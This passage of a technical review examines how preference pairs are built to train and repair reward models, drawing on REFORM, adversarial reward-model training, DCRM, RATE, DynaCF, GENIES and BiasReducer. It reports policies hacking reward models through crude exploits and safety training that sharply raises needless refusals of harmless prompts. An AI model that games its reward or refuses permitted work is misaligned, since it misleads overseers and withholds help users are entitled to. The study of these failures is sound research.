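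To find bad responses that score well, they start with a language model trained on reversed preference labels, so that it tends to write bad responses. At each step this model proposes its five likeliest next tokens, and REFORM picks the one with the highest value of

r(prompt, text so far plus token) + α · log π(token),

where r is the reward model's score and π is the probability that the language model gives to the token. The first term steers the text towards a high score, and the second keeps it readable. To find good responses that score badly, they use a model trained on the normal labels and steer towards low scores.

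They run this search on the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fits best, because earlier work suggests that such pairs influence the model most. They pair each new good response with the original bad one and each new bad response with the original good one. If the reward model ranks a new pair wrongly, they add the pair to the training data. They then train a new reward model from scratch.

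The two datasets they used, the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and PKU BeaverTails, both concern safety. The first grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790 and the second from 73,907 to 81,297. (Both grew by exactly 10%, which is what two new pairs for each selected one would give if the filter had removed nothing. The number of real failures may be lower.)

Pathmanathan and Huang tested the retrained reward models by adding unnecessary text to responses, or by repeating, misspelling or capitalizing harmful words. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy than ordinary ones did, and less than RRM, which used about eight times as much data as the original set, but they did slightly worse on capitalization. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on the first dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the second, a loss of about three and nine pairs respectively out of 512 in each test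 set.

Retraining from scratch was essential. Fine-tuning the existing BeaverTails reward model on the new REFORM pairs alone reduced its accuracy to 51.5%, close to guessing. Bharadwaj and colleagues also fine-tuned existing models on small sets, but those models lost almost no accuracy. This may be because every REFORM pair is supposed to contradict the existing model, while many of Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs probably agreed with the models they fine-tuned.

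Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that REFORM finds examples of failure without explaining them. The labels also depend on the steered language model continuing to write responses of the intended kind. The researchers checked this with Gemini and GPT-4, and they suggest human review only as a possible improvement.

### Training an adversary against the reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a stronger search. They train a separate language model, the adversary, by reinforcement learning to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. If the target's score r₁ is above its average for ordinary responses to the prompt, the adversary's reward is

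r₁ − λ · r₂,

where r₂ is the second model's score and λ is between 8 and 12. Otherwise the adversary receives a much lower reward. The large λ matters because two reward models can disagree about how good a response is without either considering it bad. In a simulation with a larger reward model in place of human judgement, the full method succeeded 93% of the time by a strict standard. Giving both scores equal weight cut this to 16%.

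The researchers attacked three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the adversary's response higher than another response but the judge preferred the other one. By human judgement, the adversary succeeded in 100% of cases against a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% against NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron 70B and 79% against its Nemotron 340B. Training a policy for too long on the same reward models succeeded in 18% to 24% of cases. The faults were crude and differed between the models. One gave too high a score to responses that repeated the prompt, another did not penalize nonsense in the middle of a long text, and the third gave higher scores to text without punctuation.

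Bukharin and colleagues built each training pair with an ordinary response that had an above-average score as the chosen response and the adversary's response as the rejected one. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked.

Policies trained with the resulting reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. Their peak quality in the simulation was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a later decline. The reward model's RewardBench average rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, with a gain of 2.9 points on Chat-Hard and a loss of 1.1 on ordinary chat. The process took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as standard training. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the policies worse, probably because the adversary's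 responses were too similar.

This method misses any fault that both reward models share. If neither gives any weight to candour, a response's lack of it will not make their scores differ.

### New exploits after a repair

A policy can still exploit other faults in a reward model after the known ones are repaired. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) studied a policy that acts as a clinical counsellor in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. Its reward kept rising during training, but its score on an independent counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end, when about 60% of its replies began with "Okay".

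In another run, a language model read samples of the policy's replies and identified 20 bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. Baldo and colleagues used this list to build about 15,000 pairs. Each pair matched a high-scoring reply that had none of the habits with a reply to the same prompt that had at least one. The team added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so and retrained the reward model.

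Its accuracy on held-out pairs barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a policy with it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The exploits were mostly different from the earlier ones, which suggests that the pairs had removed many of the old faults and the policy had found new ones.

This need not contradict Bukharin and colleagues' result. Baldo and colleagues retrained only once, and faults may remain even if a particular attack fails after two rounds. In both studies, ordinary accuracy changed by less than a point whether or not the repair delayed the decline, so it was a poor guide to the repair's effect.

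Baldo and colleagues prefer to correct the policy's reward during training. They kept the original reward model but subtracted half a point for each listed habit in a reply, and updated the list as new habits appeared. The policy then ended at 3.80 on the benchmark instead of 3.37. This avoids retraining the reward model, but a judge has to check every reply.

### Safety pairs and needless refusal

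Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Developers often red-team the policy and build preference pairs from the prompts that succeed, with a safe response as chosen and a harmful response as rejected.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, automate the search. They start from the harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF and keep both responses, but an attacking model rewrites the prompt. For each new prompt x′, they calculate

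log [π(rejected | x′) / π(chosen | x′)],

where π is the policy's probability for a response, and subtract 0.2 times the same quantity for the reference model. A high result means that the new prompt makes the policy unusually likely to give the harmful response. The most effective of eight rewrites replaces the original prompt, and DPO trains the policy on the pair. The attacker also learns from its most and least effective rewrites, so it keeps looking for new weaknesses as the policy improves.

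They used direct requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, to measure harmful compliance, and XSTest's 250 harmless prompts to measure needless refusal. The table gives both rates for Mistral-7B as percentages.

| Training | Harmful compliance | Needless refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 56.25 | 20.00 |
| DPO on the original pairs | 32.50 | 29.33 |
| Rewritten prompts, attacker not trained | 31.25 | 31.56 |
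| Rewritten prompts, separate reward model rates attacks | 22.50 | 38.44 |
| Full method | 11.25 | 40.89 |

Every reduction in harmful compliance came with more needless refusal, and the full method doubled the original refusal rate. The compliance figures are all multiples of 1.25, so the test probably had only about 80 requests. The method changed little on Llama-3-8B, which already refused 44% of the harmless prompts. Harmful compliance fell from 7.50% to 6.25%, and needless refusal rose to 45.56%. Wang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and suggest adding staying useful as an explicit aim.

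The likely cause is the same as for the overcorrection of lists. If refusals appear mostly in chosen responses, the policy can learn to refuse in general. To learn when refusing is wrong, it needs pairs with harmless prompts in which the refusal is the rejected response. Pairs for candour carry a similar risk, because if doubt appears only in chosen responses, the model may start to express doubt about settled facts.

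The size of the trade-off depends on the training method. *QA-LIGN* (2025) compares DPO with a reward based on written principles. Across six general safety tests, attacks succeeded 18.4% of the time after 800 steps of DPO and 18.7% with the principle-based reward. The DPO model refused 6.5% of harmless prompts, and the principle-based reward cut that rate by about 90%. DPO did better on the harder HarmBench attacks, which succeeded 43.0% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the principle-based reward.

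*More is Less* (2025) reports that safety pairs work best when the model being trained writes both responses. Taking the chosen response from a stronger model made the training loss fall quickly and left general ability much the same, but it made the trained model easier to attack. The trained model may have learned to recognize the stronger model's style instead of what made its answers safe.

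## Whether the pairs teach the intended attribute at the intended strength

Correctly labelled pairs can still teach a reward model the wrong attribute, such as the style of the safe answers instead of their safety. This usually happens because something besides the chosen attribute also differs within the pairs. Even when the pairs differ only in the chosen attribute, the reward model may give that attribute far too much or too little weight relative to everything else.

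### Longer answers as a warning sign

RLCD's helpfulness prompts did not mention length, yet with 7B data its replies (118 tokens on average) were more than three times as long as RLAIF's. Yang and colleagues suggest that longer replies may be more helpful. Some of their other figures fit this explanation. With 30B data, RLAIF's replies averaged 85 tokens, much closer to RLCD's 108, and on harmlessness prompts RLCD's were slightly shorter than RLAIF's (73 tokens against 78), so RLCD does not always produce longer replies.

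The figure for context distillation is less reassuring. That method imitates the same chosen responses, and with 7B data its replies to helpfulness prompts averaged only 34 tokens. The chosen responses were therefore probably short, and most of the extra length must have appeared during reinforcement learning. A reward model that had learned to favor longer replies would have this effect, but so would one that had learned to favor useful detail. Finding out which it learned requires testing the reward model itself on responses that differ only in length.

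### Rewriting twice

A language model can produce a pair of responses that differ in a chosen attribute by rewriting one response, but *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows that rewriters also make changes nobody requested. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects spelling mistakes, whatever else the instructions tell it to change.

Their demonstration uses an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to the reviews that did, then asked GPT-4o to change how each review started and nothing else. A reward model scored one misspelled review at −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite started with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and it scored −5.6. In this comparison, starting with a vowel seems to lower the score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the rewrite to start with a vowel again, and this version also scored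 −5.6. Both rewrites are spelled correctly, so the difference of zero between their scores reflects the vowel alone.

The same reasoning works in general. Let a be the attribute's effect on the score, z the contribution of everything the rewriter leaves alone, and u the contribution of the things it tends to alter, such as spelling. Each rewrite replaces u with a new value:

- original: a + z + u
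- rewrite without the attribute: z + u′
- rewrite of the rewrite, with the attribute restored: a + z + u″

Subtracting the first rewrite's score from the original's gives a + u − u′, where a is the attribute's effect on the score and u and u′ are the contributions of everything else in the two texts. This misestimates a whenever rewriting itself tends to raise or lower the score. Subtracting the first rewrite's score from that of a second rewrite, which restores the attribute, gives a + u″ − u′, and this averages a if u′ and u″ have the same average. Reber and colleagues prove that the second method is right on average if the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the score without changing the attribute's effect.

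The first assumption is doubtful for candour. Adding doubts to an answer usually lengthens it, and removing them usually shortens it. Rewriting twice removes the marks the rewriter leaves but not the side effects of changing the attribute, so the two rewrites would still differ in length.

The method worked as intended in the vowel test. As Reber and colleagues added more typing errors, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further below zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to it. They also tested several leading reward models. Comparing the average scores of long and short responses gave much larger effects of length than RATE did, and they suggest that much of the reported bias towards length may come from this crude comparison. One model, from NCSOFT, was meant to correct several biases of an earlier reward model, including a preference for length. By RATE's estimate,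 it had improved less on length than it first appeared to, and it may have started to penalize complexity.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) later used the same method in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. They had a model lengthen good responses and then shorten the lengthened versions. An ordinary reward model favored one of the two lengths about three times in four, which they interpret as length bias. Their own reward model, which also accounts for how well a response reflects the prompt's intent, chose between them almost evenly, 48 to 52.

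Reber and colleagues did not train anything on their rewrites, but their finding matters for anyone who does. When a pair consists of an original and its rewrite, one of the two carries the rewriter's marks. Suppose a rewriter adds candour to an answer and the rewrite becomes the chosen response. The difference d for candour and rewriter's marks is (1, 1), and one training step from zero gives each a weight of 0.50. A developer can undo this with a pair made in the other direction, in which the rewriter removes candour from a candid answer and the original is chosen. Now d is (1, −1), and the next step moves the weights to (1.00, 0). Crome's edits have this balance, since half of them improve a response and half degrade it. CLAIR's do not, because the revision is always the chosen response. Rewriting twice avoids the problem from the start, because both responses carry the marks and d is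 (1, 0). (Another method, BiasReducer, gives the marks a separate term in the reward.)

### Wanted and unwanted differences

Developers can also inspect the pairs before training on them. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, rate each pair by how much of the difference between its responses is wanted:

DCRM = (σ(m) − 0.5) / (e + q + 1).

Here m is how much higher an existing reward model scores the chosen response than the rejected one, and it stands for the wanted difference. The edit distance e is the number of tokens that must change to turn one response into the other, and q is the gap between the model's log probabilities for the two responses before training. Together, e and q stand for the total difference. If two pairs have the same m, one with half the total difference of the other rates about twice as high.

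The table compares several datasets built from the same 60,000 prompts. For each dataset, it gives the average DCRM, rescaled for legibility, and the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of Llama-3.2-1B after training on that dataset with DPO.

| Training pairs | DCRM | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14.2 |
| Best and worst of the model's own samples | 7.53 | 22.8 |
| Gemma's answer and Mistral's, reward model picks | 1.17 | 20.0 |
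| The same answers, Gemma's always chosen | 0.44 | 10.3 |

The last two datasets contain the same responses and differ only in some of the labels. Gemma was the stronger model, but training two Llama models on labels that always chose its answer lowered six of their eight benchmark results. Huang and Goyal found consistent differences in style between the two sources, such as more emojis in Gemma's answers, and the trained models learned them.

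To see what models learn from pairs more generally, they had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between the two responses in a pair. Even in the best dataset, only 43% of these differences were improvements in a quality that mattered, such as helpfulness or truthfulness. They then compared a model's answers before and after training in the same way. The mix of changes was roughly the same as the mix of differences in the training pairs.

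Across Huang and Goyal's datasets, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in win rate, slightly stronger than that of any of its three parts. Choosing pairs from an existing pool of responses by highest DCRM, instead of largest reward gap, raised the win rate of Llama-3.2-1B from 22.8% to 24.8%, but left Llama-2-7B at 22.4%. Nearly identical responses have few differences of any kind, wanted or unwanted. When they ignored the reward gap and picked the closest pairs, Llama-2-7B reached only 14.8%.

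DCRM misses any wanted difference that its reward model does not score. If that model gives candour no weight, a pair that differs only in candour has a lead of zero and a DCRM of zero, so a developer selecting by DCRM would discard it. For such an attribute, m would have to come from a separate measure.

### Edits by rule

Editing with rules instead of a language model keeps the changes predictable. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to strip surface features from a chosen response. They remove headings and bullet points, cut repeated sentences and neutralize flattering or overconfident phrases. An edit of an ordinary answer is accepted only if the two versions overlap in at least 55% of their tokens. The threshold is 85% for mathematics and 75% for code, and in both cases every number must be preserved.

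DynaCF does not train on the edited responses. It uses them to find out which ordinary pairs the reward model is currently ranking by surface features. If stripping the chosen response changes its lead over the rejected one by a lot, the pair gets less weight in that training step:

weight = max(0.1, 1 − s),

where s is the average change in the lead, plus a penalty for edits that reverse the preference. If the lead falls from 1.2 to 0.7 without reversing, s is 0.5 and the pair counts half.

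The method helped most on RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which the worse response looks better. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. Guessing would give 50%, so the smaller model improved only from below chance to chance.

Liu and colleagues also added the edited responses to the training data, with the stripped version still labelled as better than the rejected response. This lowered the 4B model's RM-Bench average from 73.1% to 72.6%, or to 71.8% when the added pairs were given more weight. They acknowledge that their rules sometimes remove useful content. A label that was right for the full answer may then be wrong for what remains, so edits that are good enough to diagnose a problem may still be unsuitable for training.

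Measuring every pair's sensitivity only once, before training, and keeping the resulting weights throughout reduced the average to 66.4%, below the 69.0% of ordinary training. Which pairs mislead a reward model depends on what it has learned so far, so a developer can't reliably identify them from the text alone.

### What sets the weight

Now suppose that the edits are perfect. Each pair differs by one unit of candour and in nothing else, and a share p of the labels favor the candid response. If candour has weight w, the average loss is

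loss = −p log σ(w) − (1 − p) log σ(−w),

and its slope is σ(w) − p. Training therefore settles where σ(w) = p, which gives

w = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The learned weight on candour is 0.41 if 60% of the labels favor candour, 1.10 at 75%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. At 100%, no finite weight minimizes the loss, because the loss keeps falling as the weight rises. The weight therefore grows for as long as training continues. With a step size of 1, it reaches about 4.6 after 100 steps and 6.9 after 1,000.

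Labels by construction usually put the attribute on the chosen side every time, so they fall under this last case. The final weight then depends on the number of steps, the learning rate and any weight decay, rather than on how much candour matters. In the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning with β = 1, a weight of 4.60 multiplies the odds of a candid answer by about 100, while a weight of 0.50 multiplies them by 1.65. If accuracy still has its weight of 1.41, a reward model with the larger candour weight would also score a candid wrong answer above an accurate one that admits no doubt.

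The link between consistency and strength makes more sense for human comparisons. Judges make fewer mistakes when one response is much better than the other, so their agreement is some evidence of how large the difference is. Constructed labels remove these mistakes, so their consistency doesn't provide that evidence.

Even with human judges, the fitted weights reflect how consistently judges prefer an attribute, not how much it matters to them. Perhaps 99% would prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, while 75% would prefer a candid answer to an overconfident one. The weights would be 4.60 for spelling and 1.10 for candor. Given a candid answer with one spelling mistake and an overconfident answer with none, the reward model would predict a 97% preference for the overconfident one. Few of those judges would agree, but the training data wouldn't show this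 because they never compared two such answers.

The formula may also explain why labels mattered so much for Huang and Goyal's Gemma and Mistral pairs. If a stylistic habit appears in all of Gemma's answers and none of Mistral's, always choosing Gemma's answer makes p 100% and leaves the weight on that habit unlimited. The reward model preferred Gemma's answer only about 70% of the time, so its labels would limit the weight to about 0.85.

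### Attunement and persistence in counselling

A study of counselling shows what can happen when training targets one of two attributes that a good answer needs. In motivational interviewing, a counsellor helps people who are undecided about a change such as drinking less. When a client argues for staying the same, the counsellor should acknowledge this without arguing and still keep the possibility of change open. The counsellor can fail by confronting the client or by capitulating (dropping the subject to keep the client comfortable).

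Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, scored replies from 0 to 3 for attunement to the client and for persistence towards the goal. They built DPO pairs from conversations in a public collection of counselling transcripts, using chosen replies that scored at least 2 on both. The rejected replies in one dataset were confrontational, with high persistence and low attunement. In another they were capitulating, with low persistence and high attunement. An AI judge compared each trained model's replies with the original model's at 142 points where a client argued against change, in conversations on topics absent from the training data. The table gives win rates for Qwen3-8B, counting a tie as half a win, so 50% means no change.

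| Method | Persistence (%) | Attunement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO against confrontation | 40 | 61 |
| DPO against capitulation | 52 | 53 |
| DPO against both equally | 42 | 58 |
| Imitating the chosen replies | 35 | 52 |
| An added instruction, no training | 45 | 81 |

Training against confrontation made the model more attuned and less persistent. In one test conversation, a client says they do not drink many beers in a row but have five or six over an evening. The original model replied that this can still be binge drinking and asked how the client felt about that. The trained model called it a good point and dropped the subject. Persistence fell about as much in Qwen2.5-7B (39%) and Llama-3.1-8B (38%), but attunement rose only slightly in Llama (55%) and not measurably in Qwen2.5 (51%).

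Training against capitulation had almost no effect, probably because the original models rarely capitulated. They did so in only 3% to 9% of their sampled replies, while 24% to 60% of the replies were confrontational.

The confrontation pairs are meant to vary attunement and hold persistence constant, but both replies only have to score at least 2 for persistence, so a rejected reply could score 3 and a chosen one 2. Chen and colleagues also think that confrontation and persistence are entangled, because the phrases that push a client are often the ones that keep the conversation on the subject. The share of Qwen3's replies with phrases such as "you should" fell from 31% to 22%.

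They attribute the loss of persistence to preference training rather than to attunement itself, because a one-sentence instruction raised attunement more and reduced persistence less. But in their experiments, imitating the chosen replies, without any rejected ones, reduced persistence even more than DPO did. The chosen replies may have been less persistent than what Qwen3 would have written on its own, in which case some of the loss comes from the examples rather than from the penalty on confrontation.

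The pairs did not specify how far the model should move, so that depended on the strength of training. The main setting for β, which keeps a DPO-trained model close to its starting point, was 0.5. At 0.05, persistence fell to 26% and attunement rose to 73%.

The effects are small in absolute terms. Qwen3's average persistence score stayed at 2.92 out of 3 after training against confrontation, and its attunement score rose from 2.25 to 2.39. The fall in persistence shows up only when the judge compares two replies side by side. Three trained people who scored a sample agreed poorly with each other on persistence, although their majority view matched the judge's in 76% of the persistence comparisons that were not ties. The datasets were also small, with 527 pairs in the main confrontation set. But persistence fell in all nine training runs, across three models, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

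### Setting the strength

Chen and colleagues recommend training against both failures, but their mixed dataset only gave a result between those of the other two datasets. This may be because even the mixed pairs never require a choice between attunement and persistence, since the chosen reply is always good on both. In a *conflict pair*, a judge would choose between an attuned reply that drops the subject and a persistent reply that argues.

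In the medical example, a conflict pair compares an accurate answer that admits no doubt with a candid one that contains a factual error. The difference for accuracy and candour is (1, −1), so the score gap is the accuracy weight minus the candour weight. If judges choose the accurate answer 80% of the time, training on these pairs holds the gap at ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. This is true even if thousands of constructed pairs push both weights up without limit, because those pairs can be fitted at any gap. Without conflict pairs, equal numbers of perfectly labelled accuracy and candour pairs would give the two attributes equal weights, and the reward model would give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred.

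A developer must decide how to trade off the attributes before labeling a conflict pair by construction. A rule that accuracy always wins would make accuracy's lead over the other attribute grow without limit. That is right only for an absolute priority, so most conflict pairs need a judge.

Graded labels can also stop a weight from growing. The developer labels the candid response with a probability of being better, rather than as certainly better, and training settles at the corresponding weight. A label of 62% produces a weight of about 0.5. RLAIF used graded labels and RLCD did not. On human comparisons about helpfulness, the two 7B reward models were right about equally often (61% for RLAIF and 64% for RLCD), but RLCD's gave the preferred response an average probability of 60% and RLAIF's only 51%. Yang and colleagues attribute RLCD's stronger preferences to its all-or-nothing labels.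 RLAIF's labels were mostly too weak to be useful, so the usefulness of graded labels depends on the probabilities chosen. Huang and Goyal also point to several DPO variants that set a different target gap for each pair, depending on how much better the chosen response is.

Ties have a similar effect because each one acts like half a label in each direction. With as many ties as constructed pairs, p is effectively 75% and the weight settles at 1.10. With one tie for every nine constructed pairs, it settles at 2.94. Crome uses ties to shrink the weight of attributes that should not count, but a tie between a candid and an overconfident answer would also limit the weight of candor, which should count. RRM also labels some of its added pairs as ties. Lu and colleagues reproduced it with a reward model that scores each response separately, training on ties by penalizing the squared difference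 between the two scores. In their test with a 9B model, RRM raised accuracy on reasoning from 82.9% to 91.4% but lowered it on safety from 89.7% to 81.0%. RRM adds other pairs too, so the ties may not be the cause.

The simplest remedy is to mix the constructed pairs with ordinary ones, whose labels sometimes go against the attribute. Suppose 500 constructed pairs always favour candour, and 4,500 ordinary pairs that differ only in candour favour it 55% of the time. Together, 59.5% of the labels favour candour, and the weight on it settles at 0.38. Real ordinary pairs differ in many attributes at once, which makes the result harder to predict but also supplies some natural conflicts between attributes. The result depends on the proportions, and mixing also passes on the annotators' errors. When Yang and colleagues made 20% of the data human comparisons for both RLCD and RLAIF, the share of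 helpfulness comparisons that RLCD won fell from 85.4% to 55.8%. The human data had replaced most of what the constructed labels added. By contrast, Bharadwaj and colleagues mixed 250 ordinary examples into their pairs that disfavoured lists, and the reward models still overcorrected.

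## How far the learned preference carries beyond the constructed pairs

A reward model trained to prefer candid medical answers can rank new medical pairs almost perfectly and still be of little use elsewhere. Whether the preference carries is really four questions:

- Does it hold for new prompts, such as legal questions?
- Does it hold for unedited responses, which nobody rewrote to differ in candour?
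- What happens to the scores for attributes that the pairs did not vary, such as length?
- Does it hold when a policy trains against the scores and starts to write responses unlike any in the data?

A preference for candour learned from medical answers may carry over only partly to legal ones, because a neural network may represent the two partly separately. It would carry over in full if candour were a single input to a linear model. Suppose that admitting doubt in a medical answer raises a general feature for doubt by 0.5 and a feature for medical caveats by 1, while admitting doubt in a legal answer raises only the general feature, by 0.5. Training on medical pairs moves the two weights in the ratio 0.5 to 1, so the score gap on a legal pair is always a fifth of the gap on a medical one. When the model gives the candid medical answer a 99% chance of being preferred, it gives the candid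 legal answer only a 71% chance, a shortfall that testing on more medical pairs wouldn't reveal.

### New kinds of prompt

Reward models apply much of what they learn to new prompts, even without constructed pairs. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on one kind of instruction and tested them on another, in 69 combinations. A model based on LLaMA-30B and trained on pairs about Python programming picked the better answer to 84% of US history questions. Another, trained on easy pattern puzzles, picked the better answer to 75% of much harder ones.

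Clymer and colleagues then wrote tests to find out what had carried over. In some, the prompt offers a reward for answering incorrectly, such as $100 or a free personal trainer, and the reward models often failed these tests. They conclude that the models had learned to favour text that resembles ordinary internet writing and reflects the biases and motives of the people who write it. The models also tended to prefer whichever response the underlying language model found more predictable.

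In ordinary pairs, the response that follows the instruction usually also reads more naturally, so training on these pairs doesn't distinguish the two attributes. Pairs in which the more natural-sounding response is wrong would separate them, but Clymer and colleagues restricted the use of generated training data, so they did not test this. On their 15 hardest combinations, techniques that use a model's internal representations beat ordinary fine-tuning but scored near or below chance on six of them.

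LLaMA-30B is an old model, but later results support the same conclusion. Christian and colleagues found in 2026 that reward models still inherit values from the language model they start from. RewardAnything did apply principles it wasn't trained on, although both sets came from the same handwritten collection.

### Small edits to image captions

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested constructed pairs in a setting close to the linear model. They froze Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images and text, and trained only a weighted sum of the features in one middle layer. The smallest version has 2,048 such weights. The chosen response in each pair is an existing caption for an image, and the rejected one is usually the same caption with something changed, such as a red fence becoming blue. The benchmarks pair responses by other models, so they test transfer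 to new prompts and to responses that were not made by editing.

The learned preference carried over to VL-RewardBench, where the smallest version scored 66.9%, up from 56.9% before training. The largest scored 72.4%, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. But the gain was concentrated on the kind of difference the edits had introduced. The smallest version's accuracy rose from 59.8% to 76.2% on pairs that test for invented details and from 52.7% to 58.7% on reasoning. On general requests, it fell from 52.5% to 42.5%. There are only 181 general pairs, but the next two sizes also got worse on them.

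The choice of rejected caption mattered a great deal. When Li and colleagues used only captions taken from other images, the model reached 99% accuracy in training and then did worse than the untrained model on Multimodal RewardBench. They explain this with a small calculation. Suppose that each caption has a topic and is either right or wrong in its details, and that a share η of captions is right whatever the topic. A caption from another image is then just as likely to have its details right, so the details cancel out and the best-fitting score reflects only whether the topic suits the image. If the rejected caption instead keeps the topic and reverses the details, the best-fitting score gap between right and wrong details is

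ln(η / (1 − η)),

the same formula that gave the candour weight earlier.

The table compares training sets for the smallest version. All figures are percentages. The last column leaves out two of the benchmark's categories, one of which mostly reflects response length.

| Training pairs | Held-out pairs of the same kind | Multimodal RewardBench | Five categories only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, one detail changed | 82.0 | 67.3 | 57.4 |
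| Captions, every editable detail changed | 99.6 | 68.1 | 57.6 |
| Captions, mixed changes | 92 | 68.2 | 58.4 |
| Curated pairs | 55.1 | 57.7 | 54.4 |
| Curated pairs, whole model trained | 63.7 | 68.6 | 61.3 |

The curated pairs come from RLAIF-V, a public preference dataset. They levelled off lower than the edited captions when the model was frozen, but did better on the five categories once Li and colleagues trained the whole model. Curated responses differ in many ways at once, and a weighted sum of fixed features may be too simple to separate those differences. The comparison also favours the edited captions because they contain more than twice as much text for the same number of pairs.

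Accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind is a very weak indicator of transfer. Changing every editable detail instead of one made the held-out pairs almost trivial but changed the benchmark score by less than a point. Li and colleagues also tried 540 combinations of training settings, all of which reached at least 99.5% on held-out pairs. Choosing among them by their results on other data changed the benchmark score by 0.03 points.

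Two training sets can produce reward models with nearly the same benchmark score but different preferences. Li and colleagues divided the edited captions by whether CLIP, an older model that matches images to text, detected the change, and trained a reward model on each group. The two models scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the five categories. On VL-RewardBench, one scored 6.4 points higher on invented details and the other 6.6 points higher on reasoning.

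In one variant, the chosen caption was written by a person and the rejected one by a model, both for the same image. The reward model trained on these pairs scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. Li and colleagues think it had learned to tell human authors from models, which doesn't help when models wrote both responses.

### From edited responses to natural ones

The least encouraging evidence comes from a baseline in *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026). This baseline fine-tuned five existing reward models on a mix of ordinary pairs and pairs constructed to target superficial attributes such as length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. A second baseline fine-tuned the same models with RRM's method, which targets no named attributes.

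Their own method, BiasReducer, leaves the reward model's features alone and edits only the weights of its last layer. It has three steps:

1. It trains a small network to recognize seven attributes in the reward model's features, using natural differences between responses and, for most attributes, deliberate rewrites.
2. For each attribute, it computes a vector c that records how each feature varies with the attribute across ordinary responses. It then edits the last layer's weights w to w − λ · (w·c / c·c) · c. It picks the strength λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out ordinary pairs by more than two points.
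3. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores depend on them and how much each edit would change the scores. It then applies up to four edits. This step uses the dataset's responses but not its preference labels.

Suppose the weights are 1.41 for accuracy and 0.3 for length, and the method edits length at full strength (λ = 1). If accuracy and length are unrelated, c is (0, 1) and the new weights are (1.41, 0), as intended. If longer answers tend to be more accurate, c might be (0.5, 1), and the new weights are (1.01, −0.50). The scores no longer rise with length overall, but only because a penalty on length offsets the credit longer answers get for accuracy. Because of that penalty, the shorter of two equally accurate answers scores higher.

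Liu and colleagues used three benchmarks. RM-Bench-Hard uses RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the correct response has the plainer style. JudgeBiasBench includes responses rewritten to look better than they are. Arena-StyleConflict, which they built, has 1,000 pairs of unedited chatbot answers. In each pair, a person preferred the shorter answer, and the other is at least 1.3 times as long and at least as heavily formatted. The table gives average accuracy over the five reward models, with the gain in brackets.

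| Reward models | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.5 | 32.8 | 67.0 |
| Constructed pairs | 54.5 (+2.0) | 37.0 (+4.2) | 70.5 (+3.5) |
| RRM | 56.7 (+4.2) | 37.6 (+4.8) | 71.6 (+4.6) |
| BiasReducer | 60.8 (+8.3) | 50.8 (+18.0) | 73.9 (+6.9) |

Much of the improvement from the constructed pairs came from one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, which gained 7.1 points on RM-Bench-Hard, 15.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and 5.5 on JudgeBiasBench. The other four gained on average only 0.7, 1.5 and 3.0 points respectively, and one of them, InternLM2-7B, got worse on the first two benchmarks. Those four improved most on JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark that contains rewritten responses, which probably resemble the training pairs most closely. This would be expected if the learned preference transfers poorly to natural text, though the benchmarks also differ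 in difficulty.

The comparison somewhat favors BiasReducer, because its edits are selected using each benchmark's responses. When Liu and colleagues used ordinary data to fix a single edit in advance, the average gains were 6.6, 10.1 and 1.0 points, still larger than those from the constructed pairs on two benchmarks but not on JudgeBiasBench. The table may also overstate the effect of the constructed pairs, because there was no control trained on ordinary pairs alone. In He and colleagues' test on RM-Mistral-7B, ordinary data produced most of the improvement.

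Arena-StyleConflict can't detect overcorrection because it leaves out every pair in which people preferred the longer answer. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. Fein and colleagues found overcorrection in some recent reward models, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity. These models preferred concise wrong answers to correct longer ones.

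### Attributes that the pairs did not vary

Crome gives the most favourable result on untargeted attributes. The test is reWordBench, which alters RewardBench's prompts and responses in ways meant to preserve their meaning. Some alterations add quotation marks, a random web address or typos. Others translate the text into Spanish and back, or insert the comment "bad" after every line of the correct code. Crome's training included none of these alterations.

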